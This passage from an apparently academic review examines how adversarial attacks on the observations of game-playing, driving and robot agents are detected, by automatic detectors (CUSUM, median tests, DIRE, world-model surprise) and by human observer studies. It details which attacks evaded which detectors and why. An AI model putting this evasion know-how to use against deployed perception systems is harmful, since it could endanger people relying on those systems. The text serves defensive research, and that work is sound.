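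Learned distances can also fail in games with few rewards. In Freeway, the agent scores only when the chicken reaches the far side. If a batch of training frames contains no score, every reward difference is 0 and a distance of 0 between all frames satisfies the formula, so an added car would appear to change nothing. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, attribute failures of learned distances partly to this unstable dependence on sparse rewards and partly to a poorly constrained model of what happens next.

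When the altered frame shows a possible situation, a simulator avoids most of these difficulties. Researchers can set the simulator to the false scene, for example by adding the car that SHIFT-O drew, and run each action from both the true and the false scene. The differences in reward and outcome show what the false frame misrepresents, without a learned distance. A Pong frame with two balls matches no state of the game, so researchers would first have to decide which possible frame it most resembles.

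## Tests with automatic detectors

A detector gives each frame or sequence a score, such as the Wasserstein-1 distance between neighbouring frames, and raises an alarm when the score meets a preset condition. The same attack can be easy to detect under one condition and undetectable under another.

### From a score to a verdict

Suppose a detector scores whole drives. With the threshold at 6, it flags 3 of 100 normal drives and 60 of 100 attacked ones, so it has a 3% false-alarm rate and misses 40% of the attacks. If the threshold is lowered to 4, it might flag 20 of the normal drives and 90 of the attacked ones. A claim that the detector "catches 90% of attacks" would then be true but would leave out the 20% false-alarm rate.

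False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If one drive in 100 is under attack, 10,000 drives include 100 attacked ones. The stricter setting catches 60 of these but also flags 297 of the 9,900 normal drives, so only about one alarm in six is real.

Rates per frame are not comparable with rates per episode. If its errors are independent, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal frames will raise at least one false alarm in 87% of normal 200-frame episodes. Detection rates also leave out the delay between the start of an attack and the alarm, so an alarm that comes after a car has reached a crosswalk still counts as a detection.

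Researchers often compare detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random attacked sequence a higher suspicion score than a random normal one. It is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one.

### Two alarm rules

The median-absolute-deviation test sets its limit from readings taken without an attack. For example, seven of these readings might be distances of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.4 thousandths.

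1. The median reading is 0.8.
2. The readings differ from that median by 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. The median of these differences, 0.1, is the median absolute deviation.
3. With a setting of five deviations, the limit is 0.8 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.3.
4. The alarm goes off at the third reading in a row above the limit.

Medians keep one odd reading from loosening the test. A limit of five standard deviations above the mean would exceed 2 here, because the single reading of 1.4 inflates the standard deviation. That reading is also above the limit of 1.3, but a single high reading isn't enough to raise an alarm.

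If the detector then receives 0.9, 1.5, 1.6, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.7, the reading of 1.2 interrupts the first run of high values, and the alarm goes off at the seventh. If the attack began at the second reading, the delay is five steps.

CUSUM can add up excess distances just as it does the log-likelihood ratios described earlier. At each step it takes the excess over the normal level, subtracts a fixed allowance called the drift, and adds the result to a running sum. It resets the sum to zero if it becomes negative and raises the alarm if it exceeds the threshold. The table shows a run with a drift of 1.5 and a threshold of 3, with the excess over 0.8 measured in median absolute deviations.

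| Step | Reading | Excess | Excess minus drift | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 4 | 2.5 | 5.5, alarm |

No reading in this run exceeds 1.3, so the median test would not trigger. But CUSUM at these settings would also raise a false alarm at the normal reading of 1.4, which adds 4.5 to the sum in one step.

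### The verdicts in Freeway

Sun and colleagues applied both rules to the Wasserstein-1 distance between adjacent frames in Freeway. They used a limit of five median absolute deviations for the first rule, and a drift of 1.5 and a threshold of 3 for CUSUM. They give no unit for the CUSUM settings. The raw distances are around 0.001 and could never exceed a drift of 1.5, so the program must have rescaled them.

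The two rules agreed on all eleven attacks. The table sorts the attacks by SSIM, from highest to lowest. MinBest is a noise attack that lowers the network's output for the agent's best action. "Coupled" marks the version of PA-AD that limits how fast the noise can change.

| Attack | SSIM | LPIPS | Mean Wasserstein-1 (thousandths) | Verdict of both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT-O | 0.9990 | 0.0008 | 0.89 | Undetected |
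| PGD, 1/255 | 0.9972 | 0.0018 | 0.81 | Undetected |
| MinBest, 1/255 | 0.9965 | 0.0023 | 0.88 | Detected |
| PA-AD, 1/255 | 0.9957 | 0.0027 | 0.82 | Undetected |
| SHIFT-I | 0.9904 | 0.0175 | 0.84 | Undetected |
| Rotation by one degree | 0.8237 | 0.0351 | 0.80 | Undetected |
| PGD, 15/255 | 0.7461 | 0.1669 | 1.63 | Detected |
| MinBest, 15/255 | 0.6555 | 0.2155 | 1.75 | Detected |
| Shift by one pixel | 0.6045 | 0.0741 | 0.80 | Undetected |
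| PA-AD, 15/255, coupled | 0.5962 | 0.2373 | 1.63 | Detected |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 0.5891 | 0.2368 | 1.34 | Detected |

Of the 30 possible pairs of one detected and one undetected attack, the detected attack is the larger change in 24 by SSIM and 26 by LPIPS. Two of the six SSIM exceptions involve the undetected one-pixel shift, which barely affects the motion between frames but has a lower SSIM than two of the detected noise attacks. The other four SSIM exceptions and all four LPIPS exceptions involve MinBest at 1/255. The detectors flagged it, although it changes no pixel by more than one brightness level and has a better SSIM and LPIPS than four undetected attacks.

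The mean Wasserstein distance agrees with the verdicts in 29 pairs, as expected from rules that use it. The exception is SHIFT-O, which has a slightly higher mean than MinBest at 1/255 but went undetected. The order of the readings could explain this, since the median test needs three high readings in a row, or the distances and verdicts may come from different episodes.

Sun and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, so the result for MinBest is hard to interpret. Seven of the eleven attacks have mean distances between 0.80 and 0.89, close to the estimated value for normal play. If the rules flagged one normal episode in ten, the chance of at least one alarm among seven such attacks would be 52%, even if none of the attacks affected the distance. Running both rules on unattacked episodes would measure the false-alarm rate.

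The median test would almost never raise a false alarm if the distances were independent and normally distributed. Five median absolute deviations are about 3.4 standard deviations, and three such readings in a row would occur by chance about once in 20 billion tries. But real distances depend on one another, because a busy stretch of the game lasts for many frames.

"Undetected" in this table therefore means that neither of two rules raised an alarm. Each rule was run at one setting and used only the distance between neighbouring frames. The table doesn't show whether a lower threshold would have caught SHIFT-O, or how many normal episodes it would also have flagged.

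### Tests on single frames

An agent could also check whether a diffusion model produced the frame it received. Sun and colleagues tried DIRE, a published method that adds noise to an image, removes it with a pretrained diffusion model and measures the error between the result and the original. This error is usually smaller for generated images than for real ones because generated images are closer to what such a model produces. They trained a classifier on these errors, using true game frames and frames that a diffusion model generated without an attack.

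| Game | Ordinary generated frames flagged | SHIFT-O frames flagged | SHIFT-I frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97.6% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Freeway | 95.5% | 4.2% | 4.7% |

The classifier detected generated frames of the kind it was trained on, but flagged only about 4% of SHIFT's. The published results again omit the false-alarm rate, which is the share of true frames flagged. If that rate is also 4%, the classifier flags SHIFT's frames no more often than true ones. If it is 0.1%, the classifier flags SHIFT's frames about forty times as often, and 500 of them would produce around 20 flags, compared with one or none for 500 true frames. Counting flags would then expose the attack, even though most of its frames pass.

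The DIRE result also differs from the reconstruction errors reported earlier. SHIFT's frames resembled true frames in the DIRE test, but their autoencoder errors were much lower than those of true frames probably are. Both results can hold because the two tests used different networks to reconstruct the frames, but this means that the error from one network is a poor general measure of realism.

He and colleagues ran two detectors on 1,000 altered frames from each attack. EPS-AD computes a score from noisy copies of a frame and measures how far it differs from the scores of natural frames. Layer regression relies on attacks disturbing some layers of a network more than others. The table gives the share of altered Pong frames that each detector flagged.

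| Attack | EPS-AD | Layer regression |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, the simple one-step noise attack | 83% | 77% |
| EDGE | 63% | 71% |
| PA-AD | 52% | 64% |
| PIA | 44% | 41% |
| AdvRL-GAN | 43% | 34% |
| AAT | 45% | 35% |

AAT's rates ranged from 35% to 47% across Pong, Seaquest and Qbert. He et al. conclude that AAT can effectively evade detection. In Pong, AdvRL-GAN had slightly lower rates on both tests, but with 1,000 frames per attack, differences of one or two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

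Without a false-alarm rate, 45% could be a good result or no better than flagging frames at random. The rates also apply to single frames, while AAT alters every frame. If its errors were independent from frame to frame, a detector that flags 35% of altered frames would have a 99% chance of flagging at least one of ten in a row.

These results partly match the visual readings from the same paper. AdvRL-GAN had a high SSIM despite a large squared error, and both detectors flagged it relatively rarely. He et al. also considered the changes made by EDGE well hidden, but layer regression flagged 71% of its frames, a higher share than for any other attack except FGSM.

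More drastic changes to a scene can also pass this kind of test. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) describes an attack that removes objects from roadside traffic camera images. The altered frames remained very similar overall to the originals, but an object detector found far fewer objects in them. Pretrained tamper detectors classified the frames almost at random, misclassifying both authentic and altered images. An overly strict threshold for flagging tampering can't explain this result, because it would have produced misses but few false alarms.

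### Detectors that follow the sequence

Franzmeyer and colleagues do include a false-alarm rate in their detection tests. Their detector learns from normal episodes how observations usually develop and gives every step an anomaly score. They applied CUSUM to these scores and tuned it to flag 3% of normal episodes. The conventional attack in the table is a trained attacker limited only by a norm budget of 0.05 or 0.2.

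| Task | No attack | Conventional, 0.05 | Conventional, 0.2 | Learned illusory, 0.05 | Learned illusory, 0.2 | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2% | 76.3% | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| CartPole | 3.2% | 80.5% | 100% | 1.5% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.9% |
| Hopper | 2.8% | 87.4% | 95.6% | 0% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

The detector flags perfect illusory attacks about as often as the unattacked episodes in the table. Staying undetected reduced the damage, but in some tasks not by much. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the return fell from 2,595 to −1,644 under the larger conventional attack and to −241 under the learned illusory attack with the same budget, so the illusory attack caused two thirds as much loss.

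The zeros in the table are lower than an indistinguishable attack would produce. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran 200 episodes for each of five random seeds, or 1,000 in total. If 3% of normal episodes set off the alarm, an indistinguishable attack should set it off in about 30 of the 1,000, and the chance of no alarms is negligible. The attacked episodes must have been more regular than normal ones, at least by this detector's score. The rule flags only unusually high scores, so it doesn't detect that difference.

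The researchers also set the learned attack's detectability limit according to the detector's sensitivity in each task. The attack's low detection rates therefore apply to that detector, and another might detect it more often. The observations in these tasks are short lists of numbers, so the results aren't direct evidence about images.

For images, a learned world model can supply the prediction. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) traces the idea of using prediction error to detect changes in an agent's surroundings to 2006. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) use this error to reject unreliable observations, which made agents more stable when one or several sensors were noisy. The noise did not come from an attacker, who may choose changes that the model predicts well.

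*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested such a detector under attack. The attacked program, LeWorldModel, compresses each camera image into 192 numbers and predicts the numbers for the next image. Its "surprise" is the gap between the predicted and actual numbers. In one task, it must push a T-shaped block to the position shown in a goal image. Altering the goal image by at most 4/255 per pixel made the program aim for the wrong position and cut its success rate from 87% to 32%. Random noise of twice that size had almost no effect.

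The surprise detector could flag isolated altered frames but performed poorly when the altered frames were consistent over time. It could not flag an altered goal image, because the program never predicts the goal, so there is no prediction to compare it with. The same pixel limit can apply in all three cases, so a pixel norm doesn't predict whether this detector will flag a change.

### Checking the image against other evidence

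A detector can partly check cameras with overlapping views against one another. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, built one for simulated cars that compares images from three cameras and two successive frames. They tested it on blur, coloured stripes and noise that makes object detectors report objects that aren't there. These attacks reduced the driving score by up to 99%, and the new detector outperformed existing attack detectors. But they trained it on labelled examples of the same three attacks, so the results are weak evidence about other changes, such as a pedestrian neatly erased from the images.

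*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a check on the content of a single image that compares the boxes one model draws around road users with the outlines another model draws. A disagreement can reveal noise that has fooled only one of the models. A pedestrian painted out of the image would be missing from both results, so the check would find no disagreement.

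Robots also have joint sensors that measure the arm's position. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) uses these readings to check the camera image. In one test, the detector still caught full-strength attacks even though the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Attacks that became harder to detect weakened until they were about as harmful as random noise. *ActFovea* (2026) extends this kind of check by testing whether the images, their timing and the robot's actions all fit the same physical movement.

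A detector can use the agent's behaviour alone, without the image. Some robot policies write out a plan before they act, and *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests a probe that compares this plan with the action that follows. When an attacker swapped the names of objects in the written plan, the probe detected every case at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It did much worse with altered images, and the table gives those results at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

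| Image alteration | AUC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised noise, 2/255 | 0.673 | 28% |
| Optimised noise, 8/255 | 0.551 | 19% |
| Optimised noise, 16/255 | 0.692 | 36% |
| Optimised noise, 32/255 | 0.637 | 38% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.625 | 20% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.463 | 8.5% |

The size of the noise does not reliably predict whether the probe flags it. The probe flagged noise of 2/255 more often than noise of 8/255, and it flagged the strongest random noise less often than normal episodes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this strongest noise has a standard deviation of about 51 levels out of 255 and would reduce local SSIM on a plain background to about 0.02. The paper counts an attack as detected only if the AUC is above 0.7 and the probe flags more than half of the cases at a 10% false-alarm rate. By that definition, all the noise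 in the table went undetected, including grain that would be obvious to anyone looking at the image.

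## Tests with human observers

A detector's output doesn't show what a person would notice. An SSIM or LPIPS score can indicate this only if researchers have compared the measure with people's judgments, which they have done mostly for still photographs. Only one published experiment seems to have asked people to judge an agent's altered observations, and it used short clips of two simple control tasks.

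### Raising a change until it shows

The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change an observer can detect. A measure that matched human vision exactly would give every kind of change the same reading when it becomes just noticeable. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested this with photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step until the picture looked different, and could return to the original at any time. The ten kinds of change included scattered dots, solid blocks and the noise of two standard attacks. Of the 68 people who took part online, the researchers kept the 42 who passed four attention checks.

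On the cat, a block of 8 by 12 pixels became noticeable at a median change of 35 levels out of 255 in its colour values, and a block of 101 by 101 pixels at a median change of 12 levels. The table gives the corresponding norms.

| Norm | Small block, 35 levels | Large block, 12 levels | Large divided by small |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10,080 | 367,236 | 36 |
| L2 | 594 | 2,099 | 3.5 |
| 3-norm | 231 | 375 | 1.6 |
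| L∞ | 35 | 12 | 0.34 |

The 3-norm is the cube root of the sum of the cubed changes, so it gives large changes more weight than L2 does. It comes closest to treating the two blocks alike, and it also varied least across all participants and kinds of change. Sen and colleagues scaled each measure's spread by dividing it by that measure's distance between the original photograph and a black image, and another way of scaling could change the ranking.

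Even the 3-norm was far from matching what participants noticed, and no other exponent can fix this, because every pixel norm assigns the same size to two alterations that change the same number of values by the same amount. Participants noticed a change to 288 red values at 37 levels when the values were around the cat's eyes, but needed 62 levels when they were scattered over the picture. On the panda, they noticed a change to a central square at 6 levels, but needed 9.5 when the same change covered the whole picture. The researchers suspect that the square's border made the change easier to notice.

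The other measures also failed. The earth mover's distance (another name for Wasserstein-1) compared only the collections of brightness values, and it had to be far larger for participants to notice a change to the whole picture than a change to a small block. Readings of 1 − SSIM differed significantly between the whole-picture change and attack noise. A distance between network features did worst. When people just noticed a change to the macaw, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for attack noise.

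In the game frame used earlier, the 3-norm is 1.20 for the erased ball and 1.13 for noise of ±15/255. The noise is by far the larger change by both L2 and mean SSIM. The 3-norm, which matches human thresholds most closely, gives the missing ball and the obvious grain similar scores, but those thresholds came from photographs and may not apply to flat graphics.

### Ratings, glances and choices

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, asked 18 people in a laboratory to rate altered photographs. The screen showed the original on the left and the altered version on the right. Participants graded the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The researchers made 360 altered versions by applying six noise attacks, each at five strengths, to 12 photographs. They then compared the average grades with fifteen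 fidelity measures and three pixel norms. The table shows six of the eighteen, with signs ignored.

| Measure | Correlation after fitting a curve | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Most Apparent Distortion, which treats faint and obvious damage differently, did best, and L∞, the norm usually used to limit attacks on agents, did worst. Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable for judging visibility, but their results support this only for L∞. For images of equal size, PSNR is L2 on another scale, so the two rank every image identically and share second place. The difference between their scores in the first column comes from the fitted curve.

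Laidlaw and colleagues gave people much less time. Online participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and the other image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different. The table shows how often they called altered pairs different for five of the seven kinds of change.

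| Change | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of up to 2, 4 or 8 levels per pixel | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| Slight warping | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD, limited by LPIPS | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA, limited by LPIPS | 14% | 27% | 45% |

The correlation between these shares and LPIPS computed with AlexNet was 0.94, higher than for L2 or SSIM. This correlation uses averages for 21 combinations of attack and strength, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a particular altered image. The last two rows give some reason for doubt, because people noticed LPA three times as often as PPGD at the medium limit, although both attacks had the same LPIPS limits. Part of this gap may arise because PPGD's changes don't reach the limit.

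Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, asked participants to choose among images instead of answering yes or no. Twenty students and researchers saw ten small pictures, some showing traffic signs, each with up to 20 altered versions, and picked the five versions closest to the original. On average, 4.3 of a participant's five picks matched those of the rest of the group, and 3.8 matched a selection by L1 norm. Salamati and colleagues conclude that people agree with one another and differ from the L1 norm. The size of the difference is hard to judge because the number of versions varied, and random picks would match on an average of 1.25 of five with 20 versions but 2.5 with ten.

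### How the results fit together

The studies asked different things of a measure.

| Study | Task | Changes | Test of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen and colleagues | Strengthen a change until it shows | Dots, blocks and attack noise | Same reading at every threshold |
| Fezza and colleagues | Grade the damage beside the original | Attack noise from invisible to very annoying | Readings follow the grades |
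| Laidlaw and colleagues | Same or different, after brief views | Noise, warping, recolouring and others | Averages follow the share who notice |
| Salamati and colleagues | Pick the five closest versions | Altered versions that all fool a classifier | Same five picks |

L2 can correlate well with people's grades of image damage and still fail to predict when they will notice a change. In the macaw picture, people noticed attack noise at an L2 of about 1,050 but noticed a loss of contrast over the whole picture only at about 4,400. If a study contains only noise, the correlation is high because stronger noise has both a higher L2 and a worse grade. Including the contrast change would show that the same L2 can be visible for one kind of change and invisible for another. A wide range of damage also raises the correlation, since almost any measure can separate invisible noise from ruined pictures,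 but a claim of stealth depends on the narrow range around the point where people start to notice a change.

Viewing conditions can affect the results as much as the choice of measure. When people could take their time and switch back to the original, the median threshold for noticing the attack noise on the panda was about four levels per colour value. When each image appeared for one second, with a blank in between, people noticed noise of up to four levels in only 11% of answers. The two tests also used different photographs and attacks, so viewing conditions may not explain the whole gap.

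*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) explains that the human judgments behind LPIPS include two tests. In one, observers judge whether two patches are the same or different. In the other, they pick the less distorted of two patches. When both patches are obviously distorted, a measure can pick the less distorted one without predicting when distortion becomes visible, so it can do well on the second test and still fail the first.

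The studies appear to conflict over neural-network measures, which did worst in one and best in another, but they tested different measures. Sen and colleagues used the raw activations of the last hidden layer of Inception V3. They had also built the attack noise to fool Inception V3, so the noise was bound to change those activations a lot, however faint it looked. LPIPS combines several layers and scales the activations at each position. In the comparison by Laidlaw and colleagues, it was computed with AlexNet rather than the network under attack.

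*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) changed photographs along directions taken from a network's texture statistics and used each participant's answers to adjust the next image. People were less sensitive to changes in statistics from an early layer than from late ones. Steps of equal size in feature space can therefore differ in visibility depending on the layer.

### One budget, different reactions

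Recent studies confirm that a limit on how much each pixel can change is a poor guide to what people notice. In *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), 127 people graded images from several attacks, all with a per-pixel limit of 0.05, or about 13 levels. More than half rated the images from SimBA and the Square Attack "very much visible", the highest grade on the scale.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks at a budget of 16 levels. Ten participants each saw 40 altered images, but were told that only half had been altered and had to select the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each of two versions of M-Attack. These figures rank the attacks but aren't detection rates, because participants had to pick half of the images.

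A second test in that study mixed 25 altered images with 25 clean ones. Participants recognised 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 levels and 27.4% at 8. They also misjudged more clean images at the lower budget. As with automatic detectors, the detection rates mean little without the share of clean images that people wrongly flag.

Prior knowledge can raise these rates. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey of 330 people who first saw a clean image and one altered by 8/255, then judged 50 images with budgets from 0 to 8/255. The first two images showed participants what kind of flaw to look for, which a safety driver usually doesn't know.

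In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six attacks that have no limit on pixel changes. Three change colours and three redraw the photograph with a diffusion model. They collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people who had been screened for colour blindness. None of the six attacks produced imperceptible images. GPT-4o, a language model, consistently flagged the altered images from only four of the attacks, so it can't replace human viewers.

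Their standard for "imperceptible" is stricter than usual. The average rating of altered images must lie within 0.2 points of the average for real ones. In many papers, it is enough that a test finds no significant difference, but a small study can get that result simply because it has too few answers. They also compare altered images with real images from the same source, rather than with an ideal of realism. For an Atari agent, this would mean comparing altered frames with ordinary frames of the same game.

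### Flicker and motion

In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) fooled action-recognition programs by shifting the colour of each whole video frame by a different amount. They say viewers may miss this "in some cases". The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) goes further and calls the shift practically unnoticed. It also reports that a flickering coloured lamp misled several recognition programs 93% of the time. No published experiment seems to have measured how strong such flicker can become before people see it.

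Single-frame scores are a poor substitute for tests with human observers. Suppose an attacker makes the example frame 15/255 brighter and 15/255 darker on alternate steps. Each frame has a mean SSIM of about 0.98, but the whole screen jumps by 30 brightness levels between steps. A viewer would probably notice the flashing at once.

Two studies from 2025 showed people moving pictures. In *Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval* (2025), 17 experts compared the same videos under three attacks and chose the stealthiest version. They chose ViPro in 42.69% of cases, Co-Attack in 39.47% and SGA in 17.84%. If every expert judged all 43 sets of videos, they made 731 choices, and chance could easily explain the gap between ViPro and Co-Attack. The experts only compared the attacks with one another, so even the version they chose most often may be plainly visible.

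*Bones of Contention* (2025) tested moving stick figures, which some programs use to recognise human actions. Eighty online participants judged whether 10 clean and 60 altered motions looked natural and real and matched their labels, and they gave similar answers for both sets. This suggests that viewers can miss small changes to a movement. Stick figures have no texture or background, so the test could not show whether people notice grain or flicker in a camera image.

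### Ten people and two control tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested whether people could recognise illusory attacks, which are designed to keep the sequence of observations statistically normal. Ten graduate students who didn't know the study's purpose first watched a normal video of each task and then 42 short clips. Eighteen clips, each 100 frames long, showed an agent balancing a pendulum, and the other 24, each ten frames long, showed it balancing a pole on a cart. For each clip, participants said whether the system was the same as in the normal video. The table shows how often they said it was different.

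| Clip | Pendulum | CartPole | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% | 34.2% |
| Learned illusory attack | 37.0% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| Conventional attack, trained | 96.3% | 66.7% | 81.4% |
| Conventional attack, smallest change | not possible | 83.3% | 83.3% |

People clearly recognised the conventional attacks. They rejected clips with the trained attack 47 percentage points more often than normal clips, a gap too large to be due to chance even with so few participants. They also rejected a third of the normal clips, about ten times the automatic detector's false-alarm rate.

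The similarity between illusory and normal clips is much less certain. The percentages fit nine participants, not ten, with six clips in each cell, which means participants rejected 35 of 108 illusory clips and 37 of 108 normal ones. If all the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from a rejection rate about 14 percentage points lower for illusory clips to one 11 points higher. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the true uncertainty is larger. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 680 independent answers for each kind of clip.

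The published margins of error don't help, because each is a third of its percentage. For the trained attack on the pendulum, the figure is 96.3% ± 32.1%, a range that extends well past 100%.

The participants saw drawings generated from the kind of numerical observations the agents received. The results therefore concern implausible motion and can't show whether someone would notice a pedestrian missing from a camera image. The CartPole clips were so short that participants might have missed an attack they would have noticed over a whole episode. Franzmeyer and colleagues limit their conclusion to short sequences in simple environments.

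### Altered or untrue

Most of the human studies test only whether observers notice changes or tampering, not whether the image shows them what is really there. Grain added to a street scene reveals tampering but leaves the pedestrian visible. If an attack removes the pedestrian and cleanly redraws the crosswalk as empty, the image looks untouched but misinforms everyone who relies on it.

Observers in the illusory-attack study answered a different question. For an illusory clip, "the same system" is arguably the correct answer, because the pendulum obeys the same physics as before. Its position at that moment is false, but nobody could check that from the clip.

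Some studies separately ask observers what the image shows. Fazlija and colleagues require that an altered image look unmodified to people and that people give it the same label as the original. The label requirement suits attacks on classifiers, but it would rule out an attack that removes a pedestrian from a driving agent's view.

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), 121 people identified traffic signs and said whether each image was likely to appear in daily life. The second question doesn't mention attacks, so it doesn't prompt people to look for them. But it measures plausibility, and a visibly altered sign can still be plausible. The study partly attributes its own attack's success to added elements such as pandas, which make a sign look like everyday artwork.

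The participants in that study judged pictures. No published physical test seems to have recorded what people noticed from a moving car or beside a working robot. Video studies can also blur the two questions. *Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* (2026) describes a test in which online workers said whether each of 400 videos looked "suspicious or fake". A worker who said yes could have noticed odd colours or believed that the events never happened.

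Even people who see the earlier frames may miss false content. Psychologists have found that viewers often overlook large changes to a scene when a brief blank separates the two versions, an effect called change blindness. A person might therefore not notice that a pedestrian vanished during a short dropout of the camera feed, even if they would have noticed the same disappearance in continuous video. To test this, researchers could show people a driving clip, stop it and ask who is on the road. Comparing the answers with the true frames would measure false beliefs directly, and a separate question about tampering would show whether anyone suspected it.
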